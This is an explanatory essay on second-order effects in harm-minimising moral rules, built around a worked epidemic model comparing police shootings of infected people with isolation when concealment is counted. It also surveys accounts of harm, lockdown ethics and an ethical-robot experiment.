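# Second-order effects in rules that minimise harm

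## What a harm-minimising rule is and what it can leave out

A harm-minimising rule is an instruction to choose the option expected to cause the least total harm. Suppose that in a deadly epidemic the police could shoot an infected person before he infects anyone else. Comparing his death with the several he might cause seems to favour shooting him. Other infected people then hear about the shooting and hide, so doctors can't treat them and nobody can warn their contacts.

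The death of the man the police shoot is the immediate harm, meaning the harm an act does directly, before anyone reacts to it. Many writers call this the first-order effect. The infections that spread from the hiding places are a second-order effect, a further consequence that happens because people learn of an act, or expect it, and change what they do. For example, a rule that everyone knows about can drive people into hiding before the police have shot anybody. Second-order effects can also be good. A speeding fine hurts the driver who pays it, but it also makes many other drivers slow down.

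Someone can follow a harm-minimising rule sincerely, do the arithmetic correctly, and still rank the options wrongly because they counted only immediate harm. Whoever writes or judges such a rule has to decide how far beyond immediate harm to count.

### Expected harm

Nobody knows beforehand exactly what an option will lead to, so the rule uses expected harm. An option's expected harm is the sum of the harms of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) defines expected good in the same way, and requires that the probabilities be ones the evidence justifies, regardless of what the person deciding believes.

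In an invented example, a village council suspects that its well is contaminated. If the council leaves the well open, there is a 10% chance that 20 people fall ill, so the expected harm is 0.1 × 20 = 2 cases. Locking the well appears to reduce the expected harm to zero, because nobody can drink from it. But some households may then get their water from the river. If that carries a 50% chance of 6 cases, the expected harm of locking the well is 0.5 × 6 = 3 cases, which is worse than leaving it open. The council's first calculation was arithmetically correct but left out the illness caused by river water.

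Using expected harm also affects whom we can blame for a bad result. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus has a freak accident that kills him. Alice acted wrongly if we judge her by the actual consequences, but she acted well if we judge her by what anyone could have expected. In the same entry, Bob feeds his children a rotten hamburger without noticing the rot because he wasn't paying attention. A police chief who never thought about hiding is much more like Bob than like Alice, because he could easily have foreseen it. The second-order effect therefore belongs in his estimate of expected harm even if he didn't think of it.

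### Judging acts and judging rules

Act consequentialism is the view that an act is right if no available alternative has better consequences. Applying a harm-minimising rule case by case is similar, but the classic utilitarians (Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick) counted pleasure as well as pain. A version that counts only the bad is called negative utilitarianism, and a long-standing objection to it is that a government could leave no pain behind by painlessly killing everyone. Act consequentialism is a claim about what makes an act right, and its defenders nearly always deny that people should decide by calculating, just as golfers don't work out the physics of the ball before each shot (a comparison from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). People often lack the information, or getting it would be more trouble than the decision is worth, and they make mistakes,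 especially in a hurry or in their own favour. Hodgson, Hospers and Harsanyi also argued that trust would break down in a society of calculators, because each person would fear that others might lie or steal whenever they calculated that it was best, though Singer and Lewis disagreed. In practice, according to the online introduction *types of utilitarianism*, act utilitarians regard "don't lie" and "don't kill" as guidelines to follow almost always.

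Rule consequentialism is the view that an act is right if it is allowed by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. George Berkeley, writing in 1712, was arguably the first to hold it. The useful test is what would happen if everyone were permitted to do something, rather than if everyone did it. If nobody had children, the species would die out, yet a person who has none does nothing wrong, because enough people want children anyway. In a case philosophers call Transplant, a surgeon could kill a healthy patient, in hospital for routine tests, and use his organs to save five others. If a public rule let surgeons do this whenever they believed it would do the most good, some would misjudge, and frightened patients would stay away from hospitals. The best rules therefore forbid the operation, even when a surgeon is correct that it would do the most good. Act consequentialists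 find it odd that other surgeons' mistakes should make this surgeon's act wrong. Hooker replies in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that it can be problematic to let rules dominate people's decisions and then deny them any part in what makes acts right.

### A wrong theory or a short count

When a harm-minimising rule leads to an appalling recommendation, the theory behind the rule may be mistaken. Perhaps killing an innocent person is wrong even when it really does leave the fewest dead. Or the theory may be sound, and the person applying it may have counted too few consequences. People confuse these faults because both can produce the same recommendation, but they need very different remedies. The police chief needs a better forecast if he left out the hiding, but that forecast won't persuade anyone who thinks the theory is false.

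Different versions of Transplant can separate mistakes in counting harms from faults in the theory. In the bare version, a natural objection is that patients would stop trusting doctors, which is an objection to how the harms were counted. Philosophers usually add that the source of the organs will stay secret and that nobody will catch the surgeon. Most people still find the operation abominable, and their objection must then be to the theory itself.

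Act consequentialism itself does not justify leaving out indirect effects. In its traditional form, it counts what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "all upshots", meaning everything for which the act is a causally necessary condition. If infected people would not have hidden without the shooting, then the hiding counts, and so do the infections it causes.

One could turn the short count into a theory by borrowing the legal notion of proximate cause. Suppose a man gives a friend a set of steak knives. The pattern on the handles happens to remind her of something horrible her husband did, and she stabs him to death. Most people, and the law, would say that she caused the death and the giver did not, because her voluntary act came in between. Concealment (hiding a fact, such as an infection, from those who would act on it) is always somebody else's voluntary act, so a rule limited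 to proximate consequences would leave out nearly every second-order effect. The entry's author thinks the idea is worth considering but knows of nobody who has developed it. It looks like a poor guide for officials, because a person who catches the disease from someone in hiding is just as ill, and the officials, unlike the man who gave the knives, could foresee it.

People in the effective altruism movement, who try to use evidence to do the most good, often use the term "naive consequentialism" for counting only the direct and immediate effects of an action. The EA Forum's *Naive vs. sophisticated consequentialism* page gives the term two meanings. A naive consequentialist may be someone who tries at every moment to be moved by what consequentialism requires, or someone who overlooks the less direct and less immediate effects of her actions. The page illustrates the second meaning with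 a person who breaks a commonsense moral rule because the immediate effects look good, and so lowers trust in society and in her own group.

The label "naive consequentialism" also makes rebuttal too easy. The essay *naive consequentialism as a thought terminating cliche* describes the usual exchange, in which a critic says that a utilitarian doctor would have to kill one patient to save two, and the utilitarian answers that this would endanger everyone's trust in medicine and do more harm than good. That answer may well be correct, but it doesn't include an estimate. To show that a count of harms left out something that matters, one has to name the missing consequence and give some reason to think it is likely enough and large enough to change how the options rank.

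### Bentham, Bastiat and Merton on the short count

Utilitarians noticed the problem early. Jeremy Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), divided the mischief of an act into a primary and a secondary part. In a highway robbery, the primary mischief falls on identifiable people: the traveller, and also the creditor and the son who were expecting some of his money. The secondary mischief spreads over the community and consists of alarm, the fear of travellers who read about the robbery in the newspaper, and danger, the real chance of further robberies. A robber who escapes punishment gives others the idea and weakens whatever was holding them back. Danger is closer to a second-order effect because it depends on people changing what they do, whereas alarm is painful even to a traveller who takes the same road as before. Bentham also saw that the secondary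 consequences can be good when the primary ones are bad. His example was punishment, which hurts the offender but may prevent much more harm than it causes, because it frightens those tempted to copy him.

The best-known statement came from the French economist Frédéric Bastiat, in *What is Seen and What is Not Seen* (1850). He wrote that an act or a law has a series of effects, of which only the first is immediate and visible; the rest come later, and "we are lucky if we foresee them." In his example, a boy breaks a window, and onlookers console the father by saying that glaziers must live. The glazier does earn six francs, but the father would otherwise have spent them on something else, such as shoes. The shoemaker therefore loses what the glazier gains, and the father has a window where he could have had a window and shoes. Bastiat thought the lesson also applied to morals and hygiene.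 People learn about later effects either from experience, as when they find out that fire burns by being burned, or from foresight, and he wanted to replace experience with foresight wherever he could.

The broken window is not quite a case of hiding, though, because the shoemaker's loss doesn't depend on anyone's reaction. He loses the sale even if he never hears about the window. We notice his loss only when we ask what the father would have done with the money if the window had stayed whole. Bastiat's example is therefore mostly about the choice of comparison, while his general remark about a series of effects also covers reactions. He also claimed that disastrous later consequences almost always follow a favourable first one. A broken window and a few bad habits cannot establish a claim that broad, and a rule-writer who treated it as a law would reject nearly every act with an immediate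 benefit.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why people fail to see such consequences coming. Mica (2015), in *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, reports that sociologists almost unanimously credit his 1936 paper on the unanticipated consequences of social action with starting their debate on the subject. She summarises his explanations as ignorance and complexity, error, the "imperious immediacy" of interests, the immediacy of basic values, and public predictions. Merton used the imperious immediacy of interests to mean that a person can want the intended result so badly that he never considers what else the act will do.

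These explanations call for different remedies. An official who does not know that people hid during an earlier epidemic needs the record of it. An official desperate to bring down tomorrow's case count may have that record and not read it. A fixed list of questions to answer before acting would probably help him more than further research. Merton's point about public predictions applies most closely to the shooting. If the police announce that they will find and shoot the infected, they give every infected person a reason to hide, which makes the prediction less likely to come true.

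### Harm reduction is something else

A harm-minimising rule requires choosing the least harmful of all possible policies, whereas harm reduction only requires making things less harmful than they would otherwise be. In drug policy, harm reduction covers services such as needle exchanges and methadone treatment, which aim to make drug use less dangerous for people who have not stopped. A needle exchange succeeds if fewer of its clients catch HIV than would have done without it, and nobody running it has to have compared it with every other policy. Harm reduction is closer in spirit to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as progressive consequentialism, the view that people ought to make the world better than it would be if they did nothing, but need not improve it as much as they can. (Australia's national drug strategy uses "harm minimisation" differently, as an umbrella term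 for reducing supply, demand and harm together.) Second-order effects matter to both harm reduction and harm-minimising rules. For example, drug users will stay away from a needle exchange if they expect its staff to call the police.

### The choices, in order

Two people applying "cause the least harm" could reach different answers unless the rule's writer specifies the following. The early choices constrain the later ones.

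1. What counts as harm, and compared with what. The writer may count deaths alone, or add illness, fear and loss of liberty. The baseline is the alternative with which one compares an act when measuring its harm, and shooting an infected man looks much worse beside the offer of a hospital bed than beside doing nothing.
2. Whose harm counts. This is the rule's scope, the set of people or other beings whose harm goes into the sum. It might or might not include the infected man himself, or people across the border.
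3. Over what time frame. A count that closes after a week may end before anyone who hid has infected anybody.
4. Whether to judge the act or the policy. A policy is a standing way of acting in every case of a kind, which others can come to predict. A single shooting that stays secret may have hardly any second-order effects, and a policy of shooting cannot stay secret for long.
5. How much concealment to expect, and how much loss of trust, meaning a fall in people's willingness to rely on or cooperate with an agent or institution. Loss of trust can spread to people who were never infected and whom the police never threatened.
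6. Whether the answer survives a test. The writer takes the indirect effects out of the sum, or reverses them, and looks at what the rule then recommends.

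## The pandemic shooting example worked with numbers

The shooting of the infected man is a thought experiment, so most of its numbers have to be invented. Even if the numbers stay fixed, a harm-minimising rule changes its recommendation as more consequences are counted. It first recommends that the police shoot him, then that they isolate him, and then goes back to recommending that they shoot him. Once everybody knows that the police shoot infected people, the recommendation depends on how many infected people still report themselves.

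Psychologists have used similar stories. MoCa's *Moral Stories* is a collection built to compare people's moral judgements with those of language models. In one story, a health worker in an African village sees a man approaching who carries Ebola but is immune to its deadly effects. If he enters the village, 119 people will catch the virus and die. Most of the 25 people who answered would shoot him. In another version, the health worker warns the village council so that its members will shoot the man, and a majority agreed to that too.

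The story mentions no other infected people who might hear of the shooting and hide. Körner and Deutsch (2022) object in *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* that in standard dilemmas every consequence is certain and known to the person choosing. In *Moral judgment reloaded*, Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014) revised 46 such dilemmas and removed the promise that "nobody will ever find out" from two of them, partly because nobody can be certain of that. But readers of a story without the promise still don't learn what people do when they find out, and the numbers below are an attempt to add that.

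### The town and the disease

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects. If R is 2, 10 cases lead to 20 more, and those lead to 40. An outbreak dies out when R stays below 1. At an R of 0.5, for example, 10 cases lead to 5, and those lead to 2 or 3. R depends on what people do about a disease as well as on the disease, so epidemiologists write R₀ for its value when nobody is immune and nobody is trying to control the spread.

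The town has 100,000 people, of whom 10 are infected at the start, and nobody is immune. The other assumptions are as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| R₀ | Reproduction number without controls | 2.5 |
| f | Share of infected people who die of the disease if nobody shoots them | 0.5 |
| a | Share of a person's transmission that comes after the point at which he could be detected | 0.9 |
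| p | Share of infected people who report themselves if the response is isolation | 0.8 |
| q | Share who report themselves if the response is shooting | 0.8 at first, then lower |
| h | Share of a reported person's later transmission that isolation stops | 0.9 |

Once shot, a person who reports himself infects no one else. The police never find infected people who don't report themselves, and they never mistake a healthy person for an infected one.

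The model's structure comes from *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (2004), in which Fraser, Riley and colleagues examined whether the simple measures that had contained SARS in 2003 would work against other diseases. They found that this depends on both R₀ and θ (theta), the share of transmission that happens before symptoms appear or comes from people who never have any. Isolating people when they fall ill cannot prevent those infections. In the town, θ is 1 − a, or 10%. Fraser and colleagues estimated that SARS had an R₀ of 2 to 4 and a θ below 11%, so the invented disease spreads much as SARS did, although it kills a far larger share of the people it infects.

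### How isolation and shooting change R

Without controls, an infected person would infect R₀ others. A share a of those infections would come after the point of detection. He reports himself with probability p, and isolation then stops a share h of the later infections. On average, therefore, isolation removes a share p × a × h of his transmission:

R under isolation = R₀(1 − pah) = 2.5 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.88

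Fraser and colleagues write the same result as R₀(1 − ε + εθ), where ε is the overall effectiveness of isolation. The two formulas match if ε = ph, which is 0.72 here, and θ = 1 − a.

For shooting, q replaces p, and h becomes 1 because a dead man infects nobody:

R under shooting = R₀(1 − qa) = 2.5 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.7

That figure assumes that people would report themselves to the police as readily as to a hospital. If they did, either policy would end the outbreak, and shooting would end it sooner.

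### Shooting compared with leaving him free

Suppose the police have found one infected man, and we count only the people he would infect himself. If they leave him free, he will infect another 2.5 × 0.9 = 2.25 people on average, of whom half, or 1.125, will die. Shooting him kills one person, so under the rule, the police should shoot him, by a narrow margin.

The margin is actually wider, because the man has a 50% chance of dying of the disease anyway. Shooting him therefore adds only 0.5 expected deaths, and 1.125 is more than twice that.

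People sometimes frame the choice this way outside philosophy. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, quotes David Ridenhour, a critic of the American military's Ebola mission to Liberia. He feared that soldiers might have to choose between shooting unarmed, possibly infected civilians and letting Ebola spread. If those were the only options, shooting could look like the lesser harm. The arithmetic is correct, but a harm-minimising rule covers all the available options, and a town with a hospital has at least one other option.

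### Shooting compared with isolating him

If the hospital isolates the man, it stops 90% of his later transmission. He then infects 2.25 × 0.1 = 0.225 people on average, causing about 0.11 deaths. Shooting him would prevent those deaths but add 0.5 expected deaths by removing his 50% chance of surviving. The expected deaths added outnumber those prevented by more than four to one, so under the rule, the hospital should now isolate him.

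Nothing about the man or the disease has changed. The police have only compared the shooting with something better than doing nothing.

Christensen and colleagues sorted their dilemmas by whether the victim would have died anyway, because people find it more acceptable to kill someone who was going to die. Each of their victims either would or would not have died, whereas the man in the town has a 0.5 chance of dying anyway. Expected harm accounts for this by counting the harm of the shooting as the difference between certain death and a 50% risk of it.

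### Following the whole chain of infection

The 0.225 people whom the isolated man infects will infect others in turn, and the count so far leaves those out. When R is below 1, one case leads on average to 1/(1 − R) cases in total, including itself. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* gives this formula for the average size of an outbreak. It is the sum 1 + R + R² + R³ and so on, with one term for each round of infection. If everyone else who reports also goes into isolation, R is 0.88 and each new case leads to 1/0.12 = 8.33 cases.

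The isolated man is therefore responsible for 0.225 × 8.33 = 1.875 infections in the long run, and for 0.94 deaths. That is more than 0.5, so the rule recommends shooting him after all.

This verdict depends on whether the man's own illness reduces the harm of killing him. Someone who counts the shooting as a full death, because the police have killed a man however ill he was, will compare 0.94 with 1 and recommend isolation. The two calculations use the same epidemiology and differ only in how they count his death.

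Individual outcomes also vary widely around the average of 8.33. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* illustrates this with a simulated outbreak among 50 people, where R starts at 1.5. If one particular person had isolated, four later infections would not have happened. If a different person had been the first case, the outbreak would have ended after three people. Police officers can't know which sort of chain an infected man belongs to, so they have to use the average.

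Looking further ahead makes the rule harsher here, even though the naive calculator's mistake is supposed to be shortsightedness. The sum follows the virus through every later round of infection but assumes that people behave exactly as before, so it includes remote effects and leaves out every second-order effect. That assumption might be right for a single shooting that nobody ever hears about.

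### When everyone knows the policy

Now suppose the police shoot every infected person who reports himself, and the whole town knows it. The sum has to cover the entire outbreak, starting from the first 10 cases.

Under isolation, 10 first cases lead to 10/(1 − 0.88) = 83 cases in all. Half of these people die, which makes 42 deaths.

If shooting does not change how many people report themselves, R is 0.7 and there are 10/(1 − 0.7) = 33 cases. The police shoot 80% of these people, about 27, and the disease kills half of the other 7 or so. The total is 30 deaths, against 42 under isolation. The police cause nearly all of the 30 deaths, but shooting is the better policy under a rule that only adds up deaths.

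It is hard to believe that people would go on reporting themselves in order to be shot, and there is evidence from real epidemics that people hide from much milder treatment. The useful thing to work out is how much concealment the policy could survive. The police shoot a share q of the infected, and half of the rest die, so the share who die is q + (1 − q)/2, or (1 + q)/2. As long as R stays below 1,

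deaths under shooting = 10 × (1 + q)/2 ÷ (1 − R), where R = 2.5 × (1 − 0.9q)

This equals the 42 deaths under isolation when q is about 0.76. The shooting policy therefore loses its advantage if reporting falls from 80% to just 76%, which happens when one in twenty of the people who would have come forward stays at home.

If reporting falls below 67%, R rises above 1 and the outbreak is no longer contained. The formula for small outbreaks then stops working, and the number of infections depends on how many people are left to infect. Epidemiologists use the final-size equation:

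z = 1 − exp(−Rz)

Here z is the share of the town that has caught the disease by the end, and exp is the exponential function. *Stochastic epidemic models* (2009) explains the equation by looking at those who escape. To stay healthy, a person has to avoid infection by every one of the people who caught the disease. When a share z has caught it, the chance of avoiding them all is exp(−Rz), and this must equal the share who did escape, 1 − z. The equation has no neat solution, so one tries values of z until the two sides agree. (Strictly, the equation should also allow for the 10 people infected at the start, but in a town of 100,000 they hardly change the answer.)

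If only 40% report themselves, R is 2.5 × (1 − 0.36) = 1.6. Trying z = 0.642 gives exp(−1.6 × 0.642) = 0.358, which is 1 − 0.642 as required. About 64,200 people catch the disease. The police shoot 25,700 of them, and 19,300 of the others die of the disease, for a total of about 45,000 deaths.

| Policy | Share reporting | R | Infections | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 80% | 0.88 | 83 | 42 |
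| Shooting | 80% | 0.70 | 33 | 30 |
| Shooting | 76% | 0.79 | 48 | 42 |
| Shooting | 70% | 0.93 | 133 | 113 |
| Shooting | 60% | 1.15 | 24,900 | 19,900 |
| Shooting | 40% | 1.60 | 64,200 | 44,900 |
| No controls | – | 2.50 | 89,300 | 44,600 |

With 40% reporting, the town ends up with about as many dead as if nobody had done anything. The shootings prevent about 25,000 infections, but they kill thousands of people who would have recovered.

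When hiding cuts reporting from 70% to 60%, deaths jump from 113 to nearly 20,000, because R passes 1. *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases* (2025) describes the same sharp rise in the final size just above that value. An outbreak can still die out by chance when R is above 1. Zero is always a solution of the final-size equation, as *Stochastic epidemics in a homogeneous community* (2018) notes, and it represents an outbreak that dies out early. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* gives the chance of this as 1/R raised to the power of the number of first cases. With 10 first cases, the chance is about 25% when R is 1.15, but only 1% when R is 1.6.

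The sharp rise matters to anyone who is unsure how people will react. Suppose the police are almost certain that reporting will stay at 80%, but think it could fall to 40%. If it stays at 80%, shooting saves about 12 lives compared with isolation. If it falls to 40%, shooting leads to about 45,000 more deaths. Assuming reporting doesn't fall under isolation, a roughly 1 in 3,800 chance of that collapse would make the expected deaths equal. Hardly anyone could predict a frightened town's behaviour with that much confidence.

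Isolation can also fail if too few people report. It stops less of each reported person's transmission than shooting does, so it needs more people to report, and it no longer controls the epidemic if reporting falls below 74%. A town that already distrusted its hospitals might therefore have an epidemic under isolation too. The case against shooting assumes that it deters more people from reporting than isolation does, which seems a safe assumption.

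### The assumptions that matter most

The death rate matters a lot because it determines both how many lives the shooting saves and how much the man loses by being shot. If the disease killed 10% of the infected instead of half, isolation would lead to about 8 deaths and shooting to 27, even if nobody hid. With everything else unchanged, shooting has any advantage only if the disease kills more than about 35% of the infected, and very few epidemic diseases are that deadly.

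The quality of isolation matters just as much. If isolation stopped 93% of later transmission instead of 90%, it would lead to fewer deaths than shooting, even with no concealment. If it stopped only 75%, R under isolation would be 1.15, and about 12,000 people would die in an epidemic that the shooting policy might have prevented. The case for shooting depends entirely on the transmission that isolation fails to stop, so officials considering that policy would probably do better to improve isolation.

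Transmission before detection limits both policies. Fraser and colleagues showed that even perfect and immediate isolation contains an outbreak only if θ is less than 1/R₀, which is 40% in the town, because each person must infect fewer than one other before he has symptoms. They estimated θ for pandemic influenza at 30% to 50%. At 30%, with 80% of the town's infected people reporting, R would be 1.24 under isolation and 1.1 under shooting, so an epidemic would follow either way. Above 40%, even shooting every infected person as soon as he fell ill would not contain the disease.

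This also means that people can do harm by hiding for only a short time. In the same paper, delay before isolation increases θ, because people go on infecting others while they wait. During the SARS epidemic in Hong Kong, patients were still taking two days or more to get to hospital, although public announcements encouraging early reporting had shortened the delay. Suppose that everyone still reports eventually, but fear of the police makes people wait longer. Shooting loses its advantage over isolation if the share of transmission after detection falls from 90% to 86%, and the outbreak escapes control if that share falls below 75%. Surveying people about whether they would report themselves, but not when, would miss this effect.

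Mistakes by the police would also count against shooting. Ridenhour wrote of civilians who were "possibly infected", but the model assumes that the police always know who is infected. If they shot 12 healthy people by mistake, along with the 27 infected ones, the policy would save no lives overall. A hospital that isolates healthy people by mistake can release them.

The model also leaves out contact tracing, in which officials find and quarantine the people a patient may have infected. Fraser and colleagues calculated that where isolation is more than 90% effective, tracing can reduce transmission by up to a further factor of four. Isolation in the town is only 72% effective overall, so tracing would help less there. Leaving it out still makes the shooting policy look better than it is, because tracing works much better when patients are alive and willing to name their contacts.

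Finally, the model treats everyone as equally likely to infect and be infected. In real outbreaks, a few people often cause a large share of the infections. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, call R₀ and θ a "useful rule of thumb" and list many other things that affect whether officials can control an outbreak, including how quickly one case leads to the next and how noticeable the symptoms are. The break-even points of 76% and 67% are too optimistic about shooting if the people who hide have the most contacts, and too pessimistic if they have few. The exact percentages therefore aren't very reliable, but the existence of a threshold, with dozens of deaths on one side and thousands on the other, doesn't depend on them.

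### When shooting still comes out ahead

Shooting is still the less harmful option in some cases. In the town where isolation stops only 75% of later transmission, about 12,000 people die. The shooting policy leads to fewer deaths than that as long as more than about 63% of the infected report themselves. If three quarters somehow still came forward, there would be about 47 deaths.

In a clearer case, twenty people are spending the winter at a polar station where there is no way to isolate anyone and no aircraft can reach them for months. One of them catches the disease, which shows on the skin before it becomes infectious, so nobody who has it can hide it. There is no outbreak elsewhere whose victims might hear what happened. If he lives among the others, he will infect about 2.5 people, and 1.25 of them will die, not counting the people they infect in turn. Killing him counts as 0.5 deaths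 by the calculation above, or 1 if his illness is ignored. Either way, a rule that counts only deaths favours killing him. Anyone who still thinks it wrong to kill an innocent carrier has to object to the rule itself, because there are no uncounted deaths that would change the answer.

Cases like this are rarer than they seem, because a story can rule out alternatives that would exist in a real place. The man in MoCa's example is walking towards the village only because he wrongly believes that the health centre can cure him, so the health worker could try shouting to him that it can't. Shooting him seems clearly better when the health worker only compares 119 lives with one.

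## Choosing what counts as harm, and compared with what

The arithmetic for the town counted only deaths, and it counted shooting a man who might have died anyway as half a death. Both were choices about what harm is, and philosophers disagree about them. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes Ben Bradley, who called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved notions.

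### Worse off than otherwise

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, call the counterfactual comparative account the most widely accepted definition of harm. It holds that an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. *Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints*, a chapter on medical ethics, defends this account with the case of a careless pharmacist who gives a sick child only part of her dose. The child gets better, so she is not worse off than before, but she would have recovered more on the full dose. The harm is the difference between the two recoveries. Applying a rule that minimises harm requires knowing how large each harm is, as well as whether it occurred.

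Pre-emption, where one cause of death acts just before another, is harder to deal with. Suppose Dan dies of a brain aneurysm at noon, one second before a firing squad's bullets hit him. Without the aneurysm he would have lived one second longer, so it did him practically no harm. The chapter accepts this, because nobody would have reason to prevent the aneurysm unless they could also stop the firing squad. That seems right for an aneurysm but much less so for a killer. If a policeman shoots Dan a second before the squad fires, then by the same reasoning the policeman has done practically no harm because the squad would have killed Dan, and the squad has done none because Dan was already dead. A rule-writer can avoid this result by judging the policeman and the squad together, against a world in which neither shoots.

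The account also seems to imply that every withheld gift is a harm. You buy a drum for Manuel, then decide to keep it and never tell him. He is worse off than he would have been with the drum, but hardly anyone would say you harmed him. The chapter's answer is that people are responsible for a harm only if they caused it or had a duty to prevent it. Some omissions do count as causes. *Designing robots that do no harm* (Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, 2023) argues that a surgical robot that leaves a sponge in a patient has caused the infection that follows, because it had already taken on the task. These answers help decide whom to blame, but they are less useful to a health department choosing between policies, since people will die if it closes the hospital, whether or not we call that harming them.

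The infected man might soon have died anyway. On the counterfactual account, killing somebody with an hour to live is a tiny harm, so a rule built on it treats killing the sickest patients as least harmful. If the rule is public, patients have a reason to hide how ill they are. The chapter's reply, in a note, is that killing a dying man may violate his rights even though it does not, on balance, make him worse off. A rule that only minimises harm does not count that violation unless its writer redefines harm to include it.

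### Bad states and violations

Elizabeth Harman's rival definition, which Richens and colleagues quote, involves no comparison. It says that a person harms someone by causing him pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. The aneurysm then harms Dan, whatever the firing squad was about to do. But if harm means causing a bad state, a thief who takes half of somebody's lottery winnings does no harm, because the winner is still in a good state. Death and surgery are also difficult cases, because being dead is arguably not a state that anybody is in, and an incision is a bad state that a sensible patient accepts.

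Another rival defines harm as a wrong, or a violation of somebody's rights. Suppose Jill outperforms Al in a calculus class, and he therefore loses a reference that would have improved his chances of a doctoral place. *Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints* accepts that she harmed him without doing anything wrong, whereas on the rival view she did not harm him. On that view, the infected man's illness, however severe, does not reduce the harm of shooting him. But the rule can then no longer help anyone find out what is wrong, because they have to know which acts violate rights before they can count the harms. The rule may also miss harms that violate nobody's rights, such as the death of someone who hides and so never sees a doctor.

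### What the baseline does to the score

People who agree on the counterfactual account can still disagree about the baseline. If we count only the infected man's own death and the deaths of people he would infect directly, shooting him leads to 1 expected death. Suppose the town's usual practice is to tell infected people to stay at home, which stops half of their later transmission.

| Baseline | Expected deaths under the baseline | Effect of shooting him instead |
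|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 1.63 | 0.63 fewer deaths |
| Usual practice (staying at home) | 1.06 | 0.06 fewer deaths |
| Best alternative (hospital isolation) | 0.61 | 0.39 more deaths |

Under every baseline, isolation leads to the fewest deaths, followed by shooting, then staying at home, then doing nothing, because subtracting the same number from every total doesn't change their order. Someone who scores all the options and picks the lowest total could therefore ignore the baseline. The baseline matters when officials look at one proposal by itself and ask whether it reduces harm, or when a rule gives more weight to making people worse off than to making them better off.

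### Killing or failing to save

During the COVID-19 lockdowns, philosophers disagreed about whether people who stay at home are saving lives or just not killing anyone. Alec Walen and Bashshar Haydar treated it as saving lives. They compared it with diverting a boulder away from a child and into your own Bugatti. Most people think you must do this, although you need not sell the car to help children in poverty. Walen and Haydar explained the difference by saying that an emergency requires help once while poverty requires it endlessly, so people owe less once a pandemic has become normal.

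Helen Frowe objected that when I avoid infecting you, I am refraining from harming you, not saving your life. People must make much greater sacrifices to avoid harming others than to save them. For example, Betty may let Alice drown if Betty would lose an arm in the rescue, but she may not trample Alice to death to escape an attacker who would cut off Betty's arm.

In her reply, *Can Staying at Home be Saving Lives and Avoiding Killing?* (2020), Fiona Woollard agrees with Frowe that someone who goes out and infects people harms them, because there is no separate threat that he merely fails to stop. But she thinks that obeying a strict lockdown is also saving lives. An order to stay at 221b Baker Street specifies where you must be, whereas an order to keep out of Scotland only rules out one place. On Woollard's theory, making a positive fact true, such as that you are at a particular address,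 counts as doing something. People who stay at home are therefore both saving others and avoiding harming them, and what they must give up is probably not quite the same as in ordinary cases of saving people or avoiding harm.

A rule that only adds up harm gives the same total whichever description is correct. But the dispute is partly about the baseline. An infected person who stays at home prevents deaths compared with living his normal life, but not compared with a world in which he doesn't exist. The dispute also affects what a government may do to people. Woollard suggests that a state may force people to stay at home even where it could not force them to rescue strangers, and that it may then owe them support, such as an income.

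### Minimising violence instead of harm

Cannon (2024), in *Public Health as If People Mattered*, proposes that governments minimise violence, which he defines as touching people, or confining them with physical barriers, without their consent. This includes arrests, forced vaccinations, and infecting someone who has not accepted the risk, even by accident. It also includes taxes, because the state threatens to imprison people who refuse to pay. A measure must prevent more violence than it introduces, and it must be the least violent way of doing so. If a disease would cause 50 units of violence, officials may not wipe it out with a programme that causes 40 when another programme would wipe it out while causing only 10.

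Cannon therefore uses the best alternative as his baseline, so he condemns New York's treatment of Mary Mallon, a cook who carried typhoid. Officials traced 53 cases and three deaths to her and confined her on an island for about a quarter of a century. He thinks the confinement probably saved lives, but finds no evidence that they first tried teaching her a safer trade or paying her not to work. He also wants officials to subtract the reactions a measure provokes from its benefits. If a vaccine mandate brings in 30% of the population but puts off 2% who would otherwise have come forward, he would credit it with 28 percentage points.

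Cannon admits that his definition is broad enough to include the sound waves every human body gives off. He leaves out economic pressure because he can't find a principle that separates coercive prices from ordinary ones, though he grants that withholding life-saving care "feels coercive". He also doesn't say how to convert an infection, an arrest and a tax bill into the same units, which is the hardest part of the calculation.

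Counting violence doesn't rule out the shooting either. Police with no hospital nearby could still argue that shooting the infected man is less violent than letting him infect others. Cannon would also require clear legal authority, but that is a separate condition. If a sick person hides and dies for lack of treatment, his death doesn't count because nobody has touched or confined him, although the infections he spreads do.

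### A robot that picks the least unsafe outcome

To program a harm-minimising rule into a machine, its designer must specify what counts as harm and which alternatives to compare. In *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Alan Winfield describes a robot that simulates how each of its possible next actions would affect itself and a nearby person. If the person is equally safe in every case, the robot keeps itself safe. Otherwise it takes the action with the "least unsafe" outcome for the person. In the experiment, another robot played a human heading for a hole it could not detect. The rescuer intercepted it every time, but the rescue depended on the other robot reacting by turning aside to avoid a collision.

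Winfield and his colleagues then added a second stand-in human. In 33 runs, the robot saved one of the two 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, although it had time to save at least one. Videos showed that it would start towards one, detect the other and turn round. Each turn may well have looked like the least unsafe next step, but turning repeatedly took so long that both reached the hole. The robot would have done better to choose either one and stick with it.

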